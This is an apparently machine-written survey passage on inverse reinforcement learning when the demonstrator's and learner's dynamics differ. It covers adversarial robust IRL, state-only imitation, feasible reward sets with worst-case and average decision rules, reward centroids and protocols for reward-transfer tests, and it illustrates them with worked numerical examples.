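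In offline IRL, the learner has only recordings and can't try actions, so it must also learn the dynamics from data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, fit a model to recorded transitions, penalise states and actions where the model is uncertain, and infer the reward inside that model. The penalty discourages the learner from explaining behaviour by outcomes that the data don't support. The method still assumes that the demonstrator believes the fitted model, so the recordings need to cover the states she visits, and her beliefs about the dynamics need to be accurate there.

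Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that the demonstrator's model equals the fitted one. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they estimate her reward and her believed dynamics together, with a prior on how accurate her beliefs are. A prior that treated her beliefs as very accurate made the policies more robust in simulated control tasks. For the cyclist who overestimates the ice, however, the same prior would favour the explanation that she believes the risk is near 5% and dislikes the café.

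## Algorithms for a demonstrator and a learner with different dynamics

Sometimes the learner cannot interact with the demonstrator's environment. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from people whose vehicles have slightly different transmissions. The car can practise with its own transmission, but it can't drive the other vehicles to find out how they respond.

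In this setting, the learner runs IRL in the target environment. It can sample from its own transition law, T_L, and has recordings from the demonstrator's environment, but it does not know that environment's transition law, T_E. Many IRL algorithms adjust a reward until the resulting policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrator. If T_L and T_E differ, it may be impossible for any policy to match these frequencies, and trying to match them distorts the reward.

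### Copying the demonstrator's accidents

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, explain why matching both states and actions fails. Dividing how often the demonstrator takes an action in a state by how often it visits that state gives the policy's probability of that action, so a learner that matched both frequencies would have to copy the demonstrator's policy. But under different dynamics, the same policy usually produces different state frequencies.

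They therefore match only the state visits (the discounted share of time spent in each state) and assume that the reward depends only on the state. The learner can still go wrong, as their main example shows. From a starting state, action a leads to G, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action b leads to D, which gives −1 at every step forever. Action a fails 10% of the time for the demonstrator, leading to D instead, but never fails for the learner.

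The demonstrator always takes a and reaches G 90% of the time. The learner can reproduce her visits only by taking b on purpose 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this policy returns 7.2, while always taking a would return 9.

The inferred reward is also wrong. A soft-optimal learner takes a 90% of the time if G's reward per step is about 0.24 higher than D's, whereas the true difference is 2. A robot that always took the best action under the inferred reward would still choose a. But if a failed 60% of the time for the demonstrator, she would mostly end up in D, even though a would still be her best choice because b never reaches G. The learner would infer that she prefers D, and a robot planning with that reward would take b and get −9.

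### How much a mismatch can cost

Viano and colleagues compare a learner trained on these demonstrations with one whose demonstrator was optimal under T_L. Let d be the ℓ1 distance between the two laws, which is the largest value over all states and actions of

Σ |T_L(s'|s,a) − T_E(s'|s,a)|, summing over s'

and let R_max be the largest reward in absolute value. If the learner can match the state visits exactly in both cases, then

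loss ≤ γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

With a state-only reward, a policy's return depends only on its state visits, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's visits gets the same return. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns in the two environments. A mismatch of d moves at most d/2 of probability between outcomes, whose values differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). This shift can happen at every step, which gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

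In the example, d is 0.2, so the bound is 18, but the loss is only 1.8. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight based on this example, although the loss is 1 − γ times the bound because the mismatch matters only once.

The loss gets much closer to the bound when the hazard recurs. Suppose that standing on a ledge earns a reward of 1 per step and lying at the bottom earns −1 per step forever. The demonstrator slips off on 1% of steps. The robot never slips, so it has to jump off on 1% of steps to match her visits. Its return is 8.35 instead of 10, so it loses 1.65, and the bound is 1.8.

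The bound also shows how accurate a simulator of the demonstrator's environment would need to be for a learner that matches her behaviour there. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires d to be under about 0.0011. For each action, the simulator must therefore misallocate less than 0.06 percentage points of probability among the outcomes.

Viano and colleagues give a condition for when matching is possible. They write the required visits as linear equations in the learner's action probabilities and prove a matrix rank condition for those equations to have a solution. The condition is necessary but, contrary to their claim, not sufficient, because it allows the "probabilities" to be negative. If the two environments in the example are swapped, so that a fails only for the learner, the learner would have to take a with probability 1.11 and b with probability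 −0.11 to reach G as often as the demonstrator. These numbers solve the equations, but no such policy exists, so the bound above doesn't cover this case. Trying to match is still harmless here, because it pushes the learner towards always taking a, which is optimal.

### Training against an opponent

The remedy proposed by Viano and colleagues is to give the learner an opponent that causes accidents during training. At each step the learner's policy, called the player, chooses the action with probability α, and the opponent chooses it with probability 1 − α. The combined policy has to match the demonstrator's visits. The algorithm repeats three steps:

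1. Calculate how often the combined policy visits each state under T_L.
2. Raise the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than the combined policy, and lower the reward of states that she visits less often.
3. Solve the game between the player and the opponent for the new reward.

For the third step, let a be the player's action and o the opponent's. The algorithm applies these updates until the values stop changing:

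Q(s,a,o) = r(s) + γ Σ [αT_L(s'|s,a) + (1 − α)T_L(s'|s,o)] V(s'), summing over s'

V(s) = log Σ exp(min Q(s,a,o)), with the minimum over o and the sum over a

The player is soft-optimal, while the opponent always takes the action with the worst expected outcome. After training, the player acts alone.

In the example with G and D, the opponent always takes b. If α = 0.9, the opponent accounts for all the accidents, so the player can take a every time and gets a return of 9 once it acts alone. If α = 0.95, the opponent is too weak to account for all of them, and the player still takes b about 5% of the time, for a return of 8.05. Setting α = 1 removes the opponent and gives the ordinary algorithm, whose return is 7.2.

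Viano and colleagues recommend setting 1 − α to about d/2. This requires a rough estimate of T_E, which the learner is assumed not to have. They suggest estimating it with methods that infer the demonstrator's dynamics, such as those of Herman and colleagues and of Reddy, Dragan and Levine.

Their general guarantee does not show that the opponent helps. The bound on the loss becomes

R_max [γd + 2(1 − α)] / (1 − γ)²

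which is larger than the bound for the ordinary algorithm whenever α is below 1. The extra term is the guaranteed price of robustness, and it remains when there is no mismatch. At α = 0.95, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, it allows a loss of 10. A separate bound, for cases where the learner can't match the visits, can favour an opponent if the worst-case dynamics are closer to T_E than T_L is. Otherwise the evidence for the method is the example and the experiments.

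The experiments used four gridworlds and a fifth grid, Objectworld, where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. With some probability, a move landed the agent on a random square. This noise ranged from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. Viano and colleagues report the returns as curves, with these patterns:

- Without an opponent, the return fell roughly in a straight line as the demonstrator's noise rose above the learner's.
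- In the test with 5% noise for the learner, α = 0.95 prevented the decline until the demonstrator's noise passed 10%, and α = 0.9 until it passed 15%. This agrees with the rule for choosing α.
- When the demonstrator's environment was less noisy than the learner's, the ordinary algorithm also did well, as in the swapped example.
- An opponent stronger than the mismatch required lowered the return slightly.

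For each grid, the main comparison shows results for the best of several values of α. This makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a designer without the true reward could not choose α this way.

In the only continuous test, a point had to cross a plane to reach a goal worth 10 while avoiding a central area with a penalty of up to 80. With probability ε, the environment ignored the chosen action and pulled the point towards the centre. The robust version, which trained both policies by trial and error, again outperformed the ordinary one on average over five runs. The test suits the method well because the noise pushes the point towards the penalty, as an opponent would.

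### Keeping the states and discarding the actions

Gangwani and Peng also discard the demonstrator's actions, but their method, indirect imitation learning (I2L), needs no estimate of the mismatch and has no opponent. It uses recordings of the learner's own behaviour as a substitute for the demonstrations:

1. The learner tries its current policy in its own environment.
2. A neural network, the critic, scores each attempt by how closely its states resemble the demonstrator's.
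3. A buffer keeps the five best attempts so far.
4. AIRL trains the policy to imitate the buffer.

The actions in the buffer are the learner's own, so they suit its dynamics. As the policy improves, better attempts replace the old ones, and the buffer's contents become more like the demonstration.

The method returns a policy. It also produces an AIRL score, but this approximates the advantage for the behaviour in the buffer, so it is not worth transferring as a reward.

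Gangwani and Peng tested I2L on simulated robots with a single demonstration of 1,000 states. The table compares I2L with GAIfO, a version of GAIL that matches pairs of successive states, when the learner was under the same gravity as the demonstrator and when it was under half as much.

| Robot | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same gravity | I2L, half gravity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
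| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

I2L scored higher on all four robots at half gravity, though it lost about half its score on Ant. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, because gravity changes the best score a robot can reach. In another test, doubling the density of Half-Cheetah's body cut state-only GAIL's score from 5,974 to 923 and I2L's from 5,240 to 3,975. When the dynamics differed, GAIL and AIRL generally did worse than I2L, even if given the demonstrator's actions.

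When the demonstrator and learner had the same dynamics, I2L beat state-only GAIL on three robots and lost to it by about 12% on Half-Cheetah.

State matching is enough when the learner needs different actions but should still go to the same places. It can even handle some changes of route. Suppose the cyclist always takes the towpath in summer, and a robot courier matches her state visits in winter, when the towpath is flooded. The road would take the robot through the junction, which she never visits, but the towpath would keep it at home far longer than she stays there. The road matches her visits better, so the robot correctly chooses it.

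The method fails when the seasons are reversed. In winter she takes the road, which works the same way all year, so in summer the robot can match her visits perfectly by taking it too. But the towpath is faster in summer, so the robot has a regret of 0.80. The states she visited depended on her own constraints, and the robot cannot tell that those constraints no longer apply.

When the dynamics differ, there may be no action that takes the learner from one of the demonstrator's states to the next. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) addresses this by training an intermediate policy, the "advisor", in the learner's environment and using it in place of the demonstrator.

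Other methods filter the demonstrations. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Cao and Sadigh that trains a model to predict the action that would produce each recorded transition, or to output "None" if the learner can't produce it. The learner then imitates only the feasible demonstrations. According to the survey, such a model can be hard to learn accurately. Filtering also discards evidence about what the demonstrator wanted, even though the learner may be able to reach the same goal by another path.

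### One policy for a range of dynamics

If designers know roughly how the dynamics may vary, they can collect demonstrations across that range. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called RIME. It needs a few sampled environments, an expert's demonstrations in each, and a learner that can practise in all of them. It returns a single policy, without a reward function.

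RIME trains a discriminator for each combination of training environment and expert. At each step, the policy's training signal comes from the expert it resembles least at that point, so it can't imitate one expert well and ignore the others.

Chae and colleagues trained it on demonstrations at 50% and 150% of normal gravity and tested it at 5% intervals in between. The table gives the average score over this range, with the lowest score in brackets.

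| Robot | RIME | GAIL on the pooled data | Behaviour cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2,887 (2,332) | 1,798 (959) | 1,130 (649) |
| Walker2d | 4,577 (4,261) | 3,287 (1,257) | 971 (313) |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,269 (3,712) | 3,689 (2,998) | 1,300 (−18) |
| Ant | 4,402 (3,910) | 3,614 (2,857) | 2,334 (1,989) |

Choosing the expert separately at each step mattered. On Hopper, a variant that compared the experts only by their average over many steps scored 2,020. The method also worked when both gravity and mass varied and the demonstrations came only from the four extreme combinations. In that setting, its lowest score on Hopper was 2,431, compared with 712 for GAIL on the pooled data. Adding demonstrations at normal gravity raised Hopper's average to 3,164 but lowered Ant's to 4,291.

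On Ant, RIME outscored the best results of policies trained at a single gravity when tested at gravities in the middle of the range. But a single policy has to compromise where the experts disagree. Suppose one cyclist demonstrates in summer and takes the towpath, another demonstrates in winter and takes the road, and the robot's state does not include the season. A policy that chooses each route half the time is equally close to both experts, but it has a regret of about 0.42 in summer and 0.37 in winter.

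A single policy is enough if the target lies within the sampled range and either the same behaviour works across that range or the robot can sense which dynamics apply. Otherwise, a reward is more useful because the robot can use it to plan again. In tests by Villin and colleagues, rewards learned from several environments beat RIME.

### Using data from the target

Some recent methods also use recordings from the target environment. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) presents AdaptDICE, which combines estimates from source and target data to decide which recorded behaviour to imitate. A parameter β sets the balance, with smaller values giving more weight to the target. Small values usually worked better when the two environments differed greatly. The paper reports that AdaptDICE consistently outperformed the baseline methods on ODRL, a benchmark for learning under changed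 dynamics. It also notes that source data are of little use if the environments are too different, so the designer still has to judge how much to rely on them.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) makes no assumption about how the dynamics have changed. The learner has demonstrations from the source and trajectories from the target without the expert's actions. Its policy can stop partway through a task. This gives it a guarantee under any change in dynamics but leaves some tasks unfinished.

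## Planning over every reward consistent with the demonstrations

Most methods described so far return one reward from the feasible set, and the robot then plans as if that reward were true. The alternative is to keep the whole set and choose a policy that does tolerably well in the target environment whichever reward is true. The rewards in the set have different optimal policies there, so the designer needs a rule for weighing them against each other.

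### The set for an optimal demonstrator

An exactly optimal demonstrator leaves more of the reward open than a soft-optimal one, who leaves one free number per state. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) described her feasible set explicitly in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, restate the result. If she visits every state, a reward fits her behaviour exactly when it has the form

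r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)V(s') − u(s,a), summing over s'

V can be any function of states. The penalty u is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. V is then the optimal value function, and −u is the advantage. In a grid with 36 squares and four moves, the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations has 144 dimensions, compared with 36 for a soft-optimal demonstrator.

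Suppose the cyclist is exactly optimal and always takes the towpath in summer. To keep the example small, let the observer know every reward except the one for taking the road from home. Her values are −1.10 at home and −1 at the junction, so

r(home, road) = −1.10 + 0.9 × 1 − u = −0.20 − u

Every u from zero upwards fits. The true reward of −1 corresponds to u = 0.80.

In practice the learner also has to estimate T. Suppose its estimate shifts one percentage point of probability from one next state to another. Each reward in the true set then differs by at most 0.009 times the range of V from the reward in the estimated set that has the same V and u. If values range over 10, the difference is at most 0.09 per step, and by the earlier regret bound, planning with the estimated reward gives a regret of at most 1.8 in the target. Metelli and colleagues analysed how such errors carry over to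 a target environment, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) added a lower bound on the data that any method needs to estimate the set. Neither result determines which reward in the set the robot should use.

### Three decision rules

Write F for the feasible set and R(π, r) for the regret of policy π in the target if r is the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by the quantity they minimise:

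- **Any consistent reward:** min R(π, r) over r in F. A policy solves this if it is optimal for at least one member of the set.
- **Worst case:** max R(π, r) over r in F ∩ B, where B is a bounded set of rewards.
- **Average:** ∫ w(r) R(π, r) dr over F, where w gives each reward a weight.

They call the first kind "best-case" methods, because such a method succeeds if the reward it happens to pick is the true one. Most IRL algorithms are of this kind.

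In winter the towpath is worth −3.57 to the cyclist and the road is worth −1.10 − u, so the road is better if u is below 2.47. The robot courier may also choose a route at random each morning and keep to it until it arrives. The table shows what the courier does if the designer rules out penalties above 4 or above 10 and weights the rest equally.

| Rule | Choice if u ≤ 4 | Choice if u ≤ 10 | Regret under the true reward |
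| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any consistent reward | Either route | Either route | 0 or 1.67 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Road on 62% of mornings | Road on 25% of mornings | 0.64 or 1.26 |
| Smallest average regret | Road | Towpath | 0 or 1.67 |

With a cap of 4, a robot that takes the road with probability p risks a regret of 1.53p if u is 4, and 2.47(1 − p) if u is 0. The two regrets are equal at p = 0.62, which limits the worst-case regret to 0.94.

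The average rule is simpler. A fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so minimising average regret is the same as planning with the average reward. Under the cap of 4, the average penalty is 2 and the road is worth −3.10. Under the cap of 10, the average penalty is 5 and the road is worth −6.10.

The two columns of choices differ only in the cap, and the summer recordings don't show what the cap should be. As the cap rises, both rules shift towards choosing the towpath, the route that copying the cyclist would give.

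### Why the worst case needs a bound, and why it is hard to compute

Without a cap, the road's possible regret is infinite. The towpath's stays at 2.47, but only because the example treats the penalty for time as known. If none of an optimal demonstrator's rewards are known, multiplying a feasible reward by a thousand gives another feasible reward and multiplies every regret by a thousand. Any policy's worst-case regret is therefore either zero or infinite. Lazzati and Metelli construct a target in which it is infinite for every policy, so the rule ranks them all equally.

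An earlier method of theirs keeps each reward between −1 and 1, so B is a cube with one dimension per state-action pair. They now object to this choice because nobody knows what bias the cube introduces compared with other bounded sets.

The worst-case problem is also generally hard to solve. For a fixed policy π and one competitor, finding the reward that most favours the competitor is easy, because the difference in their values is linear in the reward. But regret compares π with the best policy for each reward, so the search has to cover every competitor. A 36-square grid with four moves has 4³⁶ deterministic policies, about 5 × 10²¹. Regret is a convex function of the reward, so maximising it can involve many local maxima.

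### Earlier cautious methods

Worst-case reasoning has a longer history in imitation learning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several imitation algorithms solve a problem of the form

min over π of max over r [V^π_E(r) − V^π(r)]

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and r ranges over rewards built from known features. One of them comes from Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*. In the source environment, copying the demonstrator makes the bracket zero for every reward, so the solution does at least as well as she does whichever reward in the class is true. The guarantee doesn't carry over to new dynamics, where no policy may be able to match her old return.

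Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over rewards that agree with the experts' behaviour. This max-min rule is easier to compute than worst-case regret because it doesn't require finding the best policy for each reward, but it can be more pessimistic. With the cap of 4, the road could be worth as little as −5.10, while the towpath is certain to be worth −3.57. The max-min robot therefore always takes the towpath, ignoring the 2.47 it would lose if the road carried no penalty.

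Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior probability for each reward and updates it with the demonstrations. Planning with the average reward under the updated probabilities minimises expected loss. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) generalised this with risk measures in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, so that a designer can also weigh how bad the outcome might be. Conditional value at risk, a widely used risk measure, is the average return over the worst few per cent of cases. If u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, the road's average return is −3.10 over all penalties and −5.00 over the worst 5%. A robot that scores each route by a weighted mix of those two averages takes the road only if the overall average gets at least 75% of the weight.

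### Measuring what the feedback fails to settle

Under the transfer theorems of Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless only if every feasible reward makes the same behaviour optimal. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* replaces this yes-or-no test with a number, the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the uninformativeness of the feedback for a given task.

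They illustrate the difference with three actions and two feasible rewards. The first reward gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action differs, so the older test reports a failure, yet always taking the first action never loses more than Δ. They wrongly suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be better still; the equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1 that is 91% of the time, with a worst loss of about 0.09.

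A robot that plans with a single feasible reward may never find a good compromise. Suppose the two feasible rewards assign three actions the values (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The third action has a regret of only 0.5 under either reward, whereas choosing the first or second risks a regret of 1. But neither reward makes the third action optimal, and no average of them makes it the only optimal one. A reward that makes it the only optimal action lies outside the feasible set, and IRL algorithms search only inside that set.

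### Comparing two policies with Rob-ReL

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, avoids the hard part of the worst-case problem by asking a narrower question, namely how much better one given policy is than another under the unknown reward. It accepts three kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations from people whose behaviour is within a declared margin t of optimal,
- comparisons between two recorded trajectories,
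- comparisons between the behaviour of two agents, as when a passenger says which of two drivers is better.

The feedback can come from environments other than the one where the two policies will run. Each piece of feedback limits the reward to a convex set, and the difference in value between the policies is linear in the reward. Rob-ReL therefore solves two convex optimization problems to find the smallest difference m and the largest difference M that any feasible reward allows. Its answer is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the error can't exceed (M − m)/2.

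For the winter commute with a cap of 4, the road's advantage over the towpath lies between −1.53 and 2.47. The midpoint is 0.47, and the true advantage can differ from it by up to 2. Because the midpoint is positive, the road has the smaller worst-case regret of the two routes, though choosing between them at random can reduce that regret further.

Real policies and transition laws come from samples, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that Rob-ReL's answer is then within (M − m)/2 + ε of the truth with high probability. The number of recorded trajectories it needs per policy grows in proportion to

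SAH⁵ / (ε²ξ²)

apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps in a task. Exploring each demonstrator's environment takes up to S times as many. The quantity ξ is a safety margin, since the proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every item of feedback with ξ to spare. No reward can make a demonstrator better than optimal, so ξ can't exceed her declared margin t. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone declared exactly optimal, and it becomes expensive for someone declared very close to it.

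In the demonstration experiment, an agent drove along a three-lane road where it could meet a ball, a square or a triangle. A simulated user named Alice valued these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left, and the true value was 0.39. After six items of feedback, the feasible rewards gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred, and an algorithm that returned only one reward would not have shown this.

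### Reward centroids

The average rule needs weights, and a designer with no prior knowledge might reasonably weight all rewards in the cube equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice favours some policies. In their two-state example, one action in the first state stays there and the other moves to the second state, where both actions stay. A very patient demonstrator will settle on whichever action she can repeat for the highest reward per step. She can repeat one action in the first state and two in the second, so if all rewards are equally likely, she leaves the first state with probability 2/3. The policy of staying in the first state and preferring a particular action in the second has probability 1/6, whereas an unbiased prior would give each of the four policies 1/4.

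The proposed remedy is to bound the value function and the advantages instead of the rewards. With suitable scaling, every deterministic policy then corresponds to the same volume of rewards. For soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the same holds for all policies whose action probabilities are above a chosen minimum.

This choice also gives the average reward, or centroid, a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, every feasible reward consists of a V part and a penalty part. The bounds on V are symmetric around zero, so the V part averages to zero. The penalties all have the same range and so the same average. After rescaling, the centroid is

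- 1 for the demonstrator's action in a state she visits,
- 0 for any other action there,
- 1/A for every action in a state she never visits.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator who visits every state, the V part again averages out, leaving log π(a|s) as the centroid. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the centroid is the logarithm of the ratio of π(a|s) to the probability of the most likely action in that state.

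The formulas don't involve the transition law, so the learner can estimate them from recordings alone. With an optimal demonstrator, the learner only has to see each visited state once. If the demonstrator visits ten states and reaches the rarest in 5% of recordings, about 106 recordings are enough for 95% confidence. The bound for soft-optimal demonstrators is much larger because the learner has to estimate small probabilities accurately. It is about 260 million recordings for 20 states, five actions, a smallest action probability of 1%, a rarest state that again appears in 5% of recordings, and a permitted error of 0.1.

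These results are discouraging for transfer, because retraining on log π only copies a soft-optimal demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli prove a matching result for the other two models. If the demonstrator visits every state and the target has no added constraints, planning with the centroid returns the policy that was optimal in the source, which on the winter commute still takes the flooded towpath.

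They see this as a principled justification for using such rewards when nothing else is known. The strength of the argument depends on its prior, which treats positive and negative values of V as equally likely in every state. This discards any idea of what the demonstrator was trying to reach and leaves only her actions. The prior is also neutral only in the source environment. In one of their examples, with a particular choice of bounds, it treats two policies equally in the source but favours one of them two to one in the target.

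The centroid can differ from plain copying if the demonstrator visited only some states, or if the target forbids some of them. Lazzati and Metelli tested both situations in a 10-by-10 grid where the target reversed the arrow commands, so "left" moved the agent right. In one test, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The centroid policy resembled the policy that matches her state and action frequencies as closely as the new dynamics allow. Both favor her commands in the squares she visited, but the centroid weights those squares equally, while the matching policy gives more weight to those where she spent more time.

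Repeating "right" under reversed controls moves the robot the wrong way. But staying in the square where the demonstrator stopped earns a reward of 1 at every step, so a robot that gives enough weight to future rewards has reason to go there, even if it must use commands she never gave. Whether she wanted this depends on her true reward, which the comparison with the matching policy doesn't test.

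### Large state spaces

All of these methods need a description of the feasible set or its average, which is impractical to get when there are many states. In small environments where the learner can query any state and action, the number of samples needed to estimate the set grows at most with the square of the number of states. A helicopter or a car has far too many states for this. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that the feasible set can't be learned efficiently even in linear MDPs, where the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. This structure does make ordinary reinforcement learning manageable in large environments.

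Part of the difficulty is that membership is all or nothing. A reward under which the demonstrator falls short of optimal by 0.001 is outside the set, although using it in the source would do almost no harm. Lazzati and colleagues therefore grade each reward by its shortfall,

V*(r, T) − V^π_E(r, T)

and count it as compatible if the shortfall is below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, this gives the feasible set again. If the demonstrator is imperfect, they instead ask whether the shortfall lies in a range that she could plausibly have.

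The CATY-IRL algorithm classifies a candidate reward as compatible with the demonstrations or not. In a linear MDP with d features, the amount of exploration it needs to learn the dynamics grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, as H⁵d²/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of states. A version that uses fixed recordings instead of exploring works only in small environments so far.

Compatibility is useful for checking a proposed reward, but it measures fit only in the source environment. The all-zero reward is perfectly compatible with the cyclist's summer behaviour, so a designer who wants the reward to transfer still has to choose among the compatible ones.

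### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the feasible set to several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ε_k on how far she falls short of optimal under the true reward. Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within her limit. Every condition is linear, so a standard solver can search the set. They also require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which gives the limits a fixed scale.

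Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of consistent rewards. It is certain to shrink the set if her limit ε' is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs already visited and α is the share of her discounted time she spends outside them. If the others have visited 50 pairs and she spends 10% of her time elsewhere, this guarantee requires ε' to be below 0.002. That is less strict than it looks, since the average reward in an environment with 200 pairs is only 0.005.

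Two theorems bound how badly an optimal policy could score under a reward from the combined set, and one of them uses weighted averages of the demonstrators. If some weighted average of their visit frequencies is within a distance of 0.10 of the optimal frequencies, and their limits, averaged with the same weights, come to 0.02, then the optimal policy falls short by at most 0.12 under any reward in the set. Demonstrators who are each good at different parts of a task can therefore make up for one another's weaknesses.

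The other theorem requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out, but no demonstrator has to be close to optimal. This works best when the limits are tight, so even a poor demonstrator can be informative if their shortfall is known almost exactly.

Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which two established approaches, maximum entropy IRL and learning from ranked demonstrators, keep a fixed error while the bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. They report that their method beat the baselines in gridworlds and in fine-tuning language models.

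The method depends on the declared limits, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward and one that is too high leaves the set of consistent rewards large. The theory also assumes that all demonstrators act in the same environment. At best, the method recovers what a single optimal demonstrator would have revealed there, which is not enough to guarantee transfer.

### Caution against lost performance

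The cautious rules do worst when the true reward has no large penalty. With penalties of up to 10 allowed, the cyclist's robot loses 1.26 under the worst-case rule and 1.67 under the average rule, because both guard against a dislike of the road that she doesn't have. If her true penalty were 8, always taking the road would lose 5.53, and the same caution would make sense. An optimal demonstrator avoids an action whether it is dangerous or merely second best, so the demonstrations can't show which it is. A high cap on the penalty makes sense where a mistake could be severe or irreversible.

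But staying close to the demonstrator isn't always the cautious choice. In the example where outcomes G and D swap places, repeating her action loses 9. The risk of taking the towpath was limited only because the observer knew the penalty for delay.

Where no policy has an acceptable worst case, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback, or settling for a weaker guarantee if no more feedback is available. A stricter model of the demonstrator also shrinks the set of consistent rewards, but it may exclude the true one. In the commute example, one comparison would be enough. Suppose the cyclist says she prefers the road to a towpath trip that succeeds only after two floods. That towpath trip takes three steps and is worth −2.71, so her penalty for the road must be below 1.61. Under every remaining reward, the robot should take the road in winter, so all three rules choose it.

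## Transfer tests in simulated control

Planning over every feasible reward works only in small environments. Researchers who use simulated robots nearly always learn a single reward, change the simulator, and check whether the reward still produces good behaviour. A reward can fail this check for reasons unrelated to the change, so the test needs controls that rule those reasons out.

### The protocol and its controls

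Most tests follow the procedure that Fu and colleagues used for AIRL:

1. Train an expert on a known reward in the source simulator and record its behaviour.
2. Learn a reward from the recordings without using the true one.
3. Freeze the learned reward.
4. Train a new policy on it in the changed simulator, starting from random parameters.
5. Score the new policy by the true reward.

Training on the true reward in the target environment shows what score is achievable there, but that score depends on the training algorithm. On the ant with two disabled legs, Fu and colleagues reached 315.5 with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), while Arnob averaged 1,089 with SAC in what he describes as the same environment. State-only AIRL's score is 41% of Fu and colleagues' figure but only 12% of Arnob's. The comparison is fair only if the same algorithm is used with the learned and true rewards,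 for the same length of training.

A policy trained on the learned reward should also outperform a copy of the source policy, and the dynamics have to change enough that the copy performs poorly. Both of Fu and colleagues' changes were large enough, since the copied GAIL policy did badly in each. One useful measure is how much the learned reward closes the gap in score between copying the source policy and training on the true reward. State-only AIRL closed 98% of this gap in the maze and 51% on the ant, while state-action AIRL closed −6% and 5%. Unlike a plain ratio of scores, this measure also works when scores are negative, as they were in the maze.

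A random policy is the minimum baseline. If episodes end when the robot falls, a policy trained on a constant positive reward is a stricter baseline, because that reward is enough for the robot to learn to stay upright.

Chance affects the result both when the algorithm learns the reward and when the new policy trains on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned ten rewards in each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. This design can show whether a poor result came from an unlucky reward or an unlucky policy, which five runs of the whole procedure cannot do.

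The last control experiment is to train a new policy on the frozen reward in the unchanged source environment. If that policy fails, the change in dynamics did not cause the reward to fail.

### Later results on mazes and ants

Several later studies show their transfer results only as learning curves, and some depart from the protocol. Arnob did both, and his new policies started from the one trained in the source environment, which explored little in the altered maze. The results improved and became more consistent when he started episodes from varied states, reached by letting an expert act for up to 100 steps, and also when he built the policy from eight sub-policies. He used the same type of learned reward throughout, so at least part of the difficulty in the maze came from training the new policy.

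None of Arnob's variants worked on the disabled ant. He suggests that the particular leg sizes may have favoured Fu and colleagues' algorithm. But SAC policies he trained on the true reward learned to move the same body well, so the body does not explain the failure.

Qureshi and colleagues learn rewards that depend on both states and actions. They report better transfer than AIRL in a maze with a moved passage and on a crippled ant. This is consistent with the earlier argument that their shaping term is generally wrong, because a wrongly shaped reward can still work in some target environments.

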